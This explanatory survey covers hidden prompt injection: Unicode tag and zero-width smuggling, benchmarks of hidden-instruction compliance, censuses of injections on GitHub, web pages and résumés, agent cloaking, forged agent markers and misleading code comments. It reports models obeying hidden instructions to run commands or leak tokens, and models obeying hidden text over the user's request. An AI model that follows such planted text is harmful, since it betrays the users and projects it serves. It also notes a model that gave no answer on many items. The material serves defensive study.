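In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested a filter that matches suspicious strings. The Model Context Protocol is a standard that lets agents find and use external tools. Each tool comes with a description, which the agent's software shows to the user for approval and then adds to the model's context. Rashidi tried eight ways for a malicious tool provider to deliver an instruction, and all eight got it into the context. The filter missed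 four, but a user could still have seen three of those on the approval screen. Only the instruction in invisible tag characters got past both the filter and the user. The experiment did not test whether a model would obey the instruction.

Everyday software also preserves tag characters. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) put hidden tag text into common programs and copied it back out. The text survived intact in Word, Google Docs, Gmail, Outlook, Slack, PDF and others. X posts and some versions of Apple Notes removed it.

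The text then goes to the tokeniser, which in many models is byte-level, meaning that its vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes. Zhang, Tong and colleagues explain in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) that such a tokeniser can encode any Unicode text, because it can split a character without its own token into bytes. It therefore does not need to drop tag characters. However, the model may rarely have seen the resulting tokens in training. In 540 MB of public text from 40 sources, the tokeniser of the Chinese model Qwen3.8 never produced the single-byte token for F3, the first byte of every tag character.

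To explain how a model can read a message in tags, security researcher Johann Rehberger suggested in his blog post *ASCII Smuggler Tool* (Embrace The Red, January 2024) that the training data must have contained such characters. The way tags are encoded may also explain it. The tags for all the letters begin with the same three bytes, and the fourth byte is the letter's ASCII code plus 40 in hexadecimal (48 becomes 88, for example). A model that ignores the repeated bytes is left with a simple substitution cipher in which every letter is shifted by the same amount.

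*À la recherche du sens perdu* (Erziev, 2025) found evidence that models can read tag text without having learned about tags in particular. Erziev translated the request "say abracadabra" into thousands of unreadable alphabets by keeping each letter's ASCII code in the last eight bits and changing the rest of the code point. Many models understood some of these alphabets, and GPT-4o could read English written in Byzantine musical symbols. Tags have the same structure, so this ability would extend to them. Erziev proposes that models strip out the filler and solve the cipher, but calls the idea "pure speculation". Models could have this general ability and also have learned about tags in training, and a model whose training included tag text would have less to work out.

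### Discovery and repairs

Riley Goodside, then a prompt engineer at Scale AI, published the first demonstration on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco. Goodside pasted harmless-looking text into ChatGPT, and invisible instructions in it made ChatGPT create an image with DALL-E. A few days later, Rehberger released a tool that converts text to tags and back. Rehberger also pointed out that models can write tags as well as read them, so an answer could carry private data out of a conversation without the user noticing.

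OpenAI and Microsoft responded by removing the characters. Microsoft made its change to Copilot in late September 2024, according to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*, which summarises Ars Technica's reporting from October 2024. ChatGPT's web app had stopped processing the characters by then, and OpenAI's API, the interface for outside developers, had stopped accepting them only shortly before.

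Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* describes a 2025 test by Rehberger in which the coding tool Windsurf opened a file that looked empty. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as its model, Windsurf followed invisible instructions in the file and used its web access. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, apparently detected the characters but could not interpret them. Rehberger found that other coding tools, including Amp and Amazon Q Developer, handled Unicode tag characters in their own software, and that OpenAI generally did so for all users of its models.

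Google does not plan to fix Gemini's vulnerability to ASCII smuggling, which hides text in invisible Unicode characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that the security company FireTail tested six assistants in 2025. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) lists the case in a database of AI incidents. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes tests of a related method that hides text in emoji. It worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. FireTail sells software that monitors for such attacks, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but it did report that the emoji method failed on most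 of the assistants.

Claude resisted in FireTail's test but obeyed in Windsurf. Results for one company's models can also differ between products and from week to week. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger added invisible instructions to a real agent skill from OpenAI's collection. With automatic command approval switched on, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, obeyed them and ran a command on the computer. When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. The Claude website did not yet do the same for skills.

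Searches of public files found little sign of real attackers using this method. The invisible characters Rehberger found in two public collections of skills were mostly parts of emoji, along with some test cases for security scanners. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found so few passages in invisible Unicode in two million GitHub README files that they could be decoded by hand.

### Reverse CAPTCHA

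Reverse CAPTCHA, a benchmark that Graves published in March 2026, tests whether a model follows an invisible instruction inside an otherwise normal text. The name refers to CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that people can solve but programs supposedly can't. The benchmark reverses this by using text that models can read but people can't.

Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without tools, using two encodings, two framings of the hidden instruction, and four levels of help with decoding. If Graves combined every setting with every other, there were 160 combinations. The study collected 8,308 outputs, or about 52 per combination.

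One encoding used tags. The other, zero-width binary, writes each letter in binary, using two different zero-width characters for 0 and 1. The letter H is 01001000 in binary, so it becomes eight invisible characters. This is harder to read than tags because the model has to distinguish the two characters, infer which one means 1, divide the sequence into groups of eight, where it can easily miscount, and convert each group into a letter.

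Access to tools greatly increased compliance, the share of outputs in which the model followed the hidden instruction. Graves measured the difference with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, and tool use produced values of up to 1.37, equivalent to a rise from 0% to 40%, for instance, or from 20% to 83%. Tools probably help because a model can write a short program to do the conversion instead of keeping track of dozens of characters itself. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger reports a similar pattern when models were asked to write text in a two-character encoding. ChatGPT 4.5 managed this with its code tool, but the results without tools were mixed. Agents usually have such tools, so testing a chatbot without them may underestimate what an agent can decode.

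Explicit decoding instructions had an even larger effect. In one combination of model and encoding, they raised compliance by 95 percentage points, from at most 5% to at least 95%. With a hint, the model doesn't have to work out that there is a message or how to read it. The model may also take the hint as a sign that the user wants the message decoded and acted on. The rates with full hints therefore show what models are capable of. The rates without hints are closer to the risk from an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, because a visible sentence explaining how to decode invisible text would make many readers suspicious.

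OpenAI's models decoded zero-width binary, while Anthropic's did better with tags. OpenAI's filtering could explain its models' results, since a model cannot follow tags that the software has already removed. A filter for the tag block would leave zero-width characters in place, and removing those would damage Persian text. It is less clear why Anthropic's models did better with tags. Decoding tags only requires shifting each letter, but that should make them easier for every model. Erziev also found that even models from the same family tended to understand quite different encodings, so the cause may lie in training details that the companies don't publish.

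Graves found statistically significant differences between all pairs of models after correcting for multiple comparisons, so an average over the five would not describe any one of them well. The 1.37 and the 95 points are the largest effects in the study, and a typical combination would have a smaller one.

### Decoding and obeying

A hidden instruction succeeds only if it reaches the model, the model decodes it, and the model then does what it asks. The probability of success is

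P(success) = P(arrives) × P(decodes, if it arrives) × P(obeys, if it decodes).

Any of the three factors could cause a low score on a compliance test. Aiersilan and colleagues tried to isolate the first. They built a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and the chatbot follows the instruction, its answer begins with a reminder about honest work and ends with a fixed code. The researchers gave each model four assignments three times, with no hint about the hidden text, and looked for the code in the twelve answers. They also based their ratings on published reports by companies and other researchers.

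| Models | Tags reached the model | Answers with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 3.5 and 4; GPT-4, 4o and 4 Turbo; Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3.x Pro; Grok 4 Fast; Qwen3 235B | Yes | All |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1; Mistral Codestral | Yes | Fewer than half |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | None |
| GPT-5; Llama 3 and 4; Mistral Large and Medium | No | None |

The researchers infer that OpenAI removes the tags before GPT-5 receives them, an inference consistent with Rehberger's observations. They believe the tags are lost in the tokeniser for Llama and Mistral. This is doubtful for Llama 3, because its byte-level tokeniser can represent any valid character. Another step may have deleted the tags, or the model may have received them but failed to understand them.

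Graves found that compliance could depend almost entirely on hints, but Aiersilan and colleagues found perfect compliance without one. Their hidden request, however, was harmless and appeared in the user's own message, where models normally receive instructions. An attacker's instruction in a web page or a tool's description has neither advantage. Their results are therefore good evidence that many models can decode tags unaided, but weaker evidence of how often those models would follow an attacker's instructions.

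When the researchers tested newer models in August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash produced the code in all six of their runs. When the user added a sentence saying that the pasted text was only data, the code appeared in one of 16 valid runs. The added sentence did not change the tags, so the models could presumably still decode the hidden instructions and probably just followed them less often.

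A request about the form of the answer worked less well. The user asked for no reminders or extra lines at the end, which directly contradicted the hidden message. Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed the user every time, but the two larger models usually followed the invisible text instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six runs and Grok 4.5 in five.

Claude Opus 5 decoded the message but refused to follow it. It told the user that the text contained instructions in hidden characters, summarised them, and said that it had not acted on them. Better decoding therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more vulnerable, and here it allowed the model to give a warning that a model unable to read tags could not have given. GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably never received the tags, didn't mention them.

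### Code that people cannot see

In April 2026, the nonprofit MITRE added invisible Unicode to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, as T1027.018. The entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), includes any use of invisible characters to hide malicious content. It mentions prompt injection in emails and documents, but it mainly covers malware, and its only example is GlassWorm.

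GlassWorm hides malicious code from people by writing it in private-use characters, which Unicode leaves for anyone to define and editors often display as blank space. When the program containing them runs, it can convert the characters back into code and execute it. The attack works even if no language model reads the file.

In the notation of the safety condition, GlassWorm's invisible characters belong to e, the active text, because changing them changes what the program does. A rule-based filter that skipped them as blank space would be wrong about how the program it protects treats them, much like the intrusion detectors of 1998. An invisible instruction in a code comment belongs to h, because the compiler ignores it and it has an effect only if a model decodes and obeys it. MITRE suggests looking for files that contain many invisible characters and then decode and run something. This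 suits GlassWorm, but a comment addressed to a model would never meet the second condition.

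## Hidden instructions found on GitHub, on the web and in résumés

Researchers wrote most of the hidden instructions described so far to see what a model would do. In 2026, three research teams instead searched large collections of real documents for text that people had written for AI to read, and found it on GitHub, on web pages and in résumés. Outright attacks were a small part of what they found on GitHub, and most of the instructions on the web came from the sites' own operators.

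### Filtering 142.7 million items

GitHub users discuss software projects in issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests, and in pull requests, which propose code changes. Anyone with an account can post either in most public projects. Many projects now run agents that sort (triage) new issues, review pull requests or write code. These agents usually receive the raw text, including HTML comments that GitHub doesn't display.

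For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, published in November 2026, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo collected all 95.1 million public GitHub issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity. These items extended the study back to August 2025 and included all of the comments it covered.

Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of this material for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they set aside the output of review tools and text by the projects' owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false positives. Many came from people reporting vulnerabilities or discussing prompt injection. The researchers therefore looked for hidden text instead of particular phrases. Their software extracted every HTML comment, two OpenAI models classified the contents, and people checked what was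 left.

| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, leaving out routine markers from bots | 4,902,477 |
| Items that the first model suspected | 34,448 |
| Items that a second, stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Items with more than text from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Items that reviewers confirmed as containing hidden text for an AI | 2,281 |

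Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new item. Without the template check, the researchers would have flagged 7,890 people's posts for text that the projects had written.

Reviewers then opened all 5,251 remaining items. They discarded 1,901 false positives and owners' tests of their own agents, along with 1,028 markers that only conventional software read or for which they found no reader. The other 41 exclusions were declared security tests and attacks on ordinary build scripts. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, but the paper does not report how often the two agreed. Reviewers could correct only the models' false alarms, because they never saw the items the models had passed over.

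### Four uses of hidden text

The 2,281 findings come to about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo sorted them into four uses.

| Use | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
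| Defensive text | 345 | 15% | A project asks agents not to fill in a section meant for people |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to make an agent reveal secret keys |

They defined an attack by its victim, because the same words can be harmless or malicious. For example, telling an agent to skip a check is configuration when the instruction comes from the agent's own project, but an attack on the project when it comes from an outsider.

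Coordination between agents is the largest and fastest-growing use of hidden text for AI. In a project called aidevops, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. The agent with the earliest claim gets the task. Findings of this kind rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 in September, which accounts for almost all of the growth in hidden text for AI over those months. Five projects produced 56% of these findings.

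About 40% of the steering text sets the language, tone or format that a team's AI reviewer uses. Another 11% or so is plans for agents. In a pull request to pandas-stubs, a project that supports a popular Python library, one contributor hid a harmless plan for splitting the change into five parts and labelled it invisible to human reviewers.

Maintainers use defensive text mostly to manage agents that help outside contributors. In more than half of it, they reserve part of a pull request for a person, and in about a third they ask agents to identify themselves. Only 4% contains traps, such as a request that agents add robot emojis to the title, which would show maintainers that a machine wrote the contribution.

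Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets from the agent's working environment, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and 8 tried to forge its verdict on an issue. Eleven of the side jobs came from one person, who posted an issue in each of 11 repositories (project folders) and required any agent that worked on it to star all of the account's other repositories first.

Other attackers prepared more carefully. One posted an ordinary-looking bug report in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a hidden comment, the attacker addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues, named one of its real tools, and told it to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it. Of the attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent run by the project, and 9 named the agent's real tools or output fields. The attackers must have learned those names from the project's workflow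 files.

Some of these people may have been security researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an injection worked, and several targeted companies that pay for vulnerability reports. Nakibly and Babo still counted them as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it. Microsoft's Wassette was the only project that had removed an attack by an outsider.

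Maintainers write README files to introduce their projects to visitors, and visitors' agents read them. Among the two million most-starred repositories, 107 had hidden text meant for AI in their README. Only four of these contained attacks, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. A further search of 250,000 newly created repositories found no attacks.

### How an outsider could forge a marker

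Agents and scripts act on coordination markers, which makes the markers useful but also worth forging. Suppose a project's software merges a change when it finds a hidden marker recording the AI reviewer's approval. An outsider can copy the marker's format from the raw text of an earlier discussion and post the same marker under a new change. The software will accept the forgery unless it checks which account posted the comment as well as the text.

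In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. They did not examine whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, so nobody knows how many forgeries would work. They also found no attack that copied a project's real marker. In the closest case, in Microsoft's Agent Framework, an attacker posted a fake note that an issue had already passed review, but invented the note's format.

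In 533 of the 1,519 coordination findings, a script parses the marker and would respond to a forged one even if no language model misjudged it. A security scanner that skips HTML comments because GitHub doesn't display them would therefore miss text that the script acts on.

### Why 97% of the attack alarms were wrong

Of the 5,251 items that remained after the template check, the models had labelled 1,019 as attacks. Reviewers confirmed 32 of these, or about 3%. Of the others, 830 were false positives or items that the study's rules excluded, such as owners' tests of their own agents. Another 101 were coordination markers, many worded as commands, and 56 were steering or defensive text. The models had also mislabelled 11 real attacks as steering.

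This looks like a very poor classifier, but most of the problem is that attacks are so rare. Let p be the share of items that are attacks, r the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and f the share of other items that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Of the 4,902,477 items with hidden text, 43 were confirmed attacks, so p is about one in 114,000. The classifier flagged 32 of the 43, so r is 74%. It wrongly flagged 987 of the other items, so f is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. It produced 31 false alarms for each attack it caught, even though few filters have a false-alarm rate as low as 0.02%. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same r, it could wrongly flag only one item in 153,000.

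If 1% of the items had been attacks, 97% of the alarms would have been correct at the same r and f. A detector's precision in a test with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to its precision on GitHub.

The true r is probably below 74%, because the 43 exclude any attack that the models discarded before it reached the reviewers. A maintainer who automatically blocked every item with this label would mostly block harmless ones, and a researcher who counted the labels without checking them would report about 24 times too many attacks.

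Google had the same difficulty when it searched web pages for prompt injections. In early experiments, it found a large number of harmless matches, many of them in research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

### Replaying the attacks

The census doesn't show whether the attacks worked. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 attacks to three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, such as a triage agent or a code reviewer, with short standing instructions typical of that job.

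The models had four fake tools, for running a command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment, which recorded each request and did nothing else. Each model received each item twice, once as raw Markdown and once without HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs. The researchers counted a response as compliance only if the model requested the attacker's action and did not request it when the hidden text was missing. This excluded things the model would have done anyway, such as listing the files in a folder.

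| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with comments stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks. It complied with 4 of the 8 attempts to forge a verdict, 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and none of the side jobs. Forgery may work better because adding a label is part of a triage agent's normal job, whereas sending the contents of its environment to a stranger's server is not. Luna's result matters because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

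Claude Opus 5.5 followed no attacks, but in 22 of the 43 runs it returned no answer, so the issue went unsorted. In six runs it returned no answer even without the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

As expected, no model complied when the comments were removed, so the visible text of these items was not enough to produce the same actions.

An offline replay only approximates an attack on a real project. Each model gave a single response, so the researchers judged multi-step attacks only on their first step. The standing instructions were generic, and a real project's own instructions and software may add or remove defences. Projects may also run older models than these five. The sample is small, and 11 of the 43 items are versions of one person's bait. Even if all 43 attacks were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up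 to about 7%.

### Instructions on web pages

Khodayari and colleagues took the injections for their test of four page formats, described earlier, from a much larger survey. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. This half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (addresses such as www.example.org), and the search found 27,860 matches. After grouping similar matches and inspecting them, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387.

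About 70% of the injections were in parts of the response that browsers never render. More than half of the total were in HTTP headers, usually in a header that the site's operator had named "X-AI". Others were in comments, metadata and structured data for search engines. When the researchers opened the pages that had injections in ordinary HTML elements, they found 2,703 injections hidden by styling and only 236 that a visitor could see. Most of the rest had disappeared by then.

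The favourite hiding place on the web may therefore be one of the least effective, since text extractors usually discard the headers.

The researchers also identified each injection's aims. An injection can have more than one, so the counts by aim add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI's work | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
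| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this kind of disruption as offensive. But 78% of all the injections were written by site operators on their own sites, and an operator who fills a scraper's database with random numbers may well regard that as self-defence. Job applicants promoting themselves accounted for only 48 injections.

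A few people can be responsible for a large number of pages with injections. The 9,676 pages from Common Crawl belong to 285 hosts, since an operator can add the same header to thousands of pages by changing one server setting. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The researchers also looked up earlier copies of the pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the copies from a year before already contained an injection.

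The survey probably missed many other hidden instructions, because a search for known phrases, nearly all in English, doesn't find unusual wordings, other languages or encoded text. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their figures as a lower bound. They also note that Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026, after their snapshot.

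### Pages that only agents receive

An archive such as Common Crawl stores the page that a server sends to the archive's crawler. The server can send a different page to an AI agent, because many agents include their name in each request. This practice is called cloaking, and some websites have long used it to deceive search engines.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) looked for such cloaking on 4,705 of the most popular websites in October 2026. Their software requested each page as the Chrome browser and under 15 other identities, including ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT gives when it fetches a page for someone. News headlines and advertisements change from minute to minute, so the software fetched each page three times as Chrome and used the differences between those copies to set how large a change had to be to count.

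When a visitor identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 74% of the sites returned the same page they gave Chrome, 5% returned altered content and 21% refused the request. Many of the refusals were probably meant to block impostors. Anthropic's real page fetcher, which sites can recognise by its network address, received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' imitation of it. The altered content also had little to do with AI in particular, since sites altered pages for AI names in 3.2% to 4.6% of cases and for an invented research bot in 2.9%.

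Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was addressed to AI and missing from the browser's copy. Two sent documentation for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in pages it sent to AI agents, but not in those it sent to Chrome or Google's search crawler.

Someone who doubted an assistant's summary of such a page could open the page in a browser and read all of its source without finding the bank's text, because the server never sent that text to the browser. Comparing the source with the displayed page can reveal a hidden HTML comment but not cloaking.

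Openly published files for AI are much more common. About 17% of the domains that Chen and colleagues reached have an `llms.txt` file, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, this file contains directives on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. The researchers asked six open-weight models 118 questions, with such a directive either left in the file or removed. The answers matched the directive in 56.9% of cases when it was present and 50.0% when it was removed. Telling the models to treat the content as untrusted data lowered both figures but barely changed the gap between them.

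The researchers could not send requests from an AI company's network. Their survey would therefore miss sites that cloak only for verified agents, except in the sample that Anthropic fetched. The survey also compared only text, not images.

### Keywords in résumés

The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, turned all the text in an engineer's résumé black and found a line at the bottom that had been white. The applicant had used the line to instruct ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified.

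Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for similar tricks in 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. The résumés form two sets, one covering July 2024 to November 2025 and the other going back to 2019. Their detector first looks for passages in tiny letters, in nearly the same colour as the background, or with almost no visible ink. A language model then judges whether each passage is an attempt to manipulate the screening or a formatting accident.

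The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the newer set and 0.91% of the older one. In over 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instruction, only lists of skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 résumés, or seven in every 10,000 scanned, contained an instruction like the one Taylor found.

Job applicants hid keywords in résumés before language models were used to screen them. Recruitment software has long searched résumés for the skills listed in the advertisement, and it counts a skill written in white letters like any other. In the older set, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The researchers suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either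 idea.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% rate a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support that. They estimate that 86% of the detector's alarms are correct, and removing the false ones lowers the rate to about 0.9%. To check for missed cases, they examined 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged, and found no hidden text. But a sample of 100 is too small to rule out hidden text in 3% of those résumés. That would be about 1,800 more cases, twice as many as the two detectors flagged in total. The true rate could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

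Recruitment companies' own figures vary just as widely. According to The Independent, the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new system, but believes the overall share is probably in single digits. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, put the share at 1%.

Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions, so they could not tell whether the hidden text helped anyone. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related question by having a model rank ten résumés from invented applicants for an IT support job. They added a sentence to one or more of the résumés, either praising the candidate or instructing the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

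When all ten candidates had the same experience and only one résumé contained praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that résumé up by 4.2 places on average. The largest possible average gain was 4.5 places, because a résumé placed at random among ten has an average rank of 5.5. GPT-4o-mini moved the résumé up by only 0.6 places when it contained praise, but by 2.4 when it contained an instruction. In a mixed group of stronger and weaker candidates, DeepSeek moved a weaker candidate whose résumé contained an instruction up by 6.5 places, nearly to the top of the list.

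With DeepSeek, the advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick and was almost gone when eight of the ten did. If about 1% of real applicants hide text, most of them have few or no rivals doing the same, which is when the trick works best. But Baxi and colleagues tested praise and instructions, not the lists of skills that most of these applicants hide. They also used only two models, which were no longer among the best by late 2026.

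### Who writes, whose model reads, and who loses

| Setting | Who writes the text | Whose model reads it | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues and pull requests | Anyone with an account | The project's | The project and its users |
| GitHub READMEs | The project's maintainers | A visitor's | The visitor |
| Web pages | Mostly the site's operator | A scraper's, search engine's or visitor's | The scraper's owner, or people who rely on the answer |
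| Résumés | The applicant | The employer's | The employer and other applicants |

Hidden instructions on GitHub are the most dangerous for a single victim, because a stranger's text can reach an agent that holds the project's access keys. Those in a résumé can at most distort a ranking, but this may harm an applicant who never learns of it. On the web, people who hide instructions often feel wronged by the machines reading their text.

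Nakibly and Babo compare their rate of 16 findings per million items with 13 per million web pages and 1% of résumés, and describe the first two as similar. The web figure was calculated by dividing all 15,387 injections by the 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, although 3,312 of the injections came from two search engines. Counting only the injections from Common Crawl gives 10 per million.

Even the corrected figures measure different things. The GitHub researchers looked for any hidden text and then judged its purpose, so they could find a polite request in Japanese but would miss a visible attack. The web researchers looked for aggressive English phrases, visible or not, and would have missed nearly all of the coordination markers that dominate on GitHub. The résumé study counts a hidden list of programming languages as an injection even if it addresses no one. If we count only attacks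 on GitHub and only résumés with instructions, the rates become 0.3 and roughly 700 per million.

The units also differ, since one résumé usually represents one applicant's decision, while one operator can put an injection on thousands of web pages. No team counted how often a model reads the documents. Employers collect résumés to screen them, and a triage agent may open a new issue within minutes, but an instruction in an HTTP header can stay online for a year without any model reading it.

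## How comments and names mislead models that analyse code

A comment can cause an error without giving the model an order. Take this short Python function.

```python
# Adds up the prices and includes 20% tax.
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

For the prices 10 and 5, the code returns 15, but a model that relies on the comment may answer 18. A defence that looks for instructions would find none, because the comment contains only a false statement, which the model treats as evidence about the code.

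The comment may be an honest mistake, perhaps one that was true until a programmer moved the tax calculation elsewhere. Real codebases contain many outdated or irrelevant comments, as Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeCrash*. Or someone may have planted the comment so that a reviewer would overlook the missing tax. The model receives the same tokens in both cases.

Planted comments are likely to do more damage than honest mistakes, because an attacker can put a false statement right next to a flaw, word it to sound reassuring, and try other wordings if the first one fails. A test that uses one fixed comment per flaw may therefore underestimate the damage a persistent attacker can do. Allowing dozens of attempts would address this, but the results would be of little use for estimating the effect of ordinary stale comments.

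### A hundred flawed programs

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested how planted comments affect security review, where a model has to find flaws in code. Thornton wrote 100 vulnerable samples, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Most are 15 to 60 lines long, and each has one known flaw, such as a database query that includes unchecked user input. Each sample has several versions with identical code but different comments.

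| Version | Comments | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | None | 100 |
| C1 | Accurate, with warnings about the flaw | 100 |
| C2 | Neutral descriptions that don't mention security | 100 |
| C3 | Misleading descriptions, for example of an unsafe query as a safe one | 100 |
| C4 | Adversarial claims that someone has approved the code or that another system checks the input | 100 |
| C5 | Detailed fake review records with named reviewers | 30 |
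| C6 | Long, accurate comments on the safe parts and a brief dismissal at the flaw | 30 |
| C7 | False technical arguments that cite real standards and vulnerability records | 30 |

Five commercial and three open models reviewed the samples. The commercial models were tested with up to three different sets of standing instructions, while the open models received only C0 and C4, with a plain request for a security review. These reviews produced 9,366 evaluations. Another 4,646 evaluations tested defences, for a total of 14,012. A program counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained at least one keyword for that type of flaw.

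The main comparison is between bare code (C0) and code with adversarial comments (C4), both under the plain instructions. In the table, a detection is "lost" if the model found the flaw in the bare code but missed it in the commented code, and "gained" if the reverse happened.

| Model | Detection, bare code | Detection, adversarial comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
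| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

Changes in the share of missed flaws ranged from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 4, and none was statistically significant.

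The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the samples whose result changed. DeepSeek Chat gave the same result with and without comments for 94 samples, lost one detection and gained five. If the comments made no difference, each of those six changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at most one loss in six tosses is

(1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 0.109,

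because there is one way to get no losses and there are six ways to get exactly one. A result just as lopsided in the other direction would be equally surprising, so the test doubles the figure, which gives p ≈ 0.219. By convention, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. With only six changes, all six would have had to go the same way (p ≈ 0.031).

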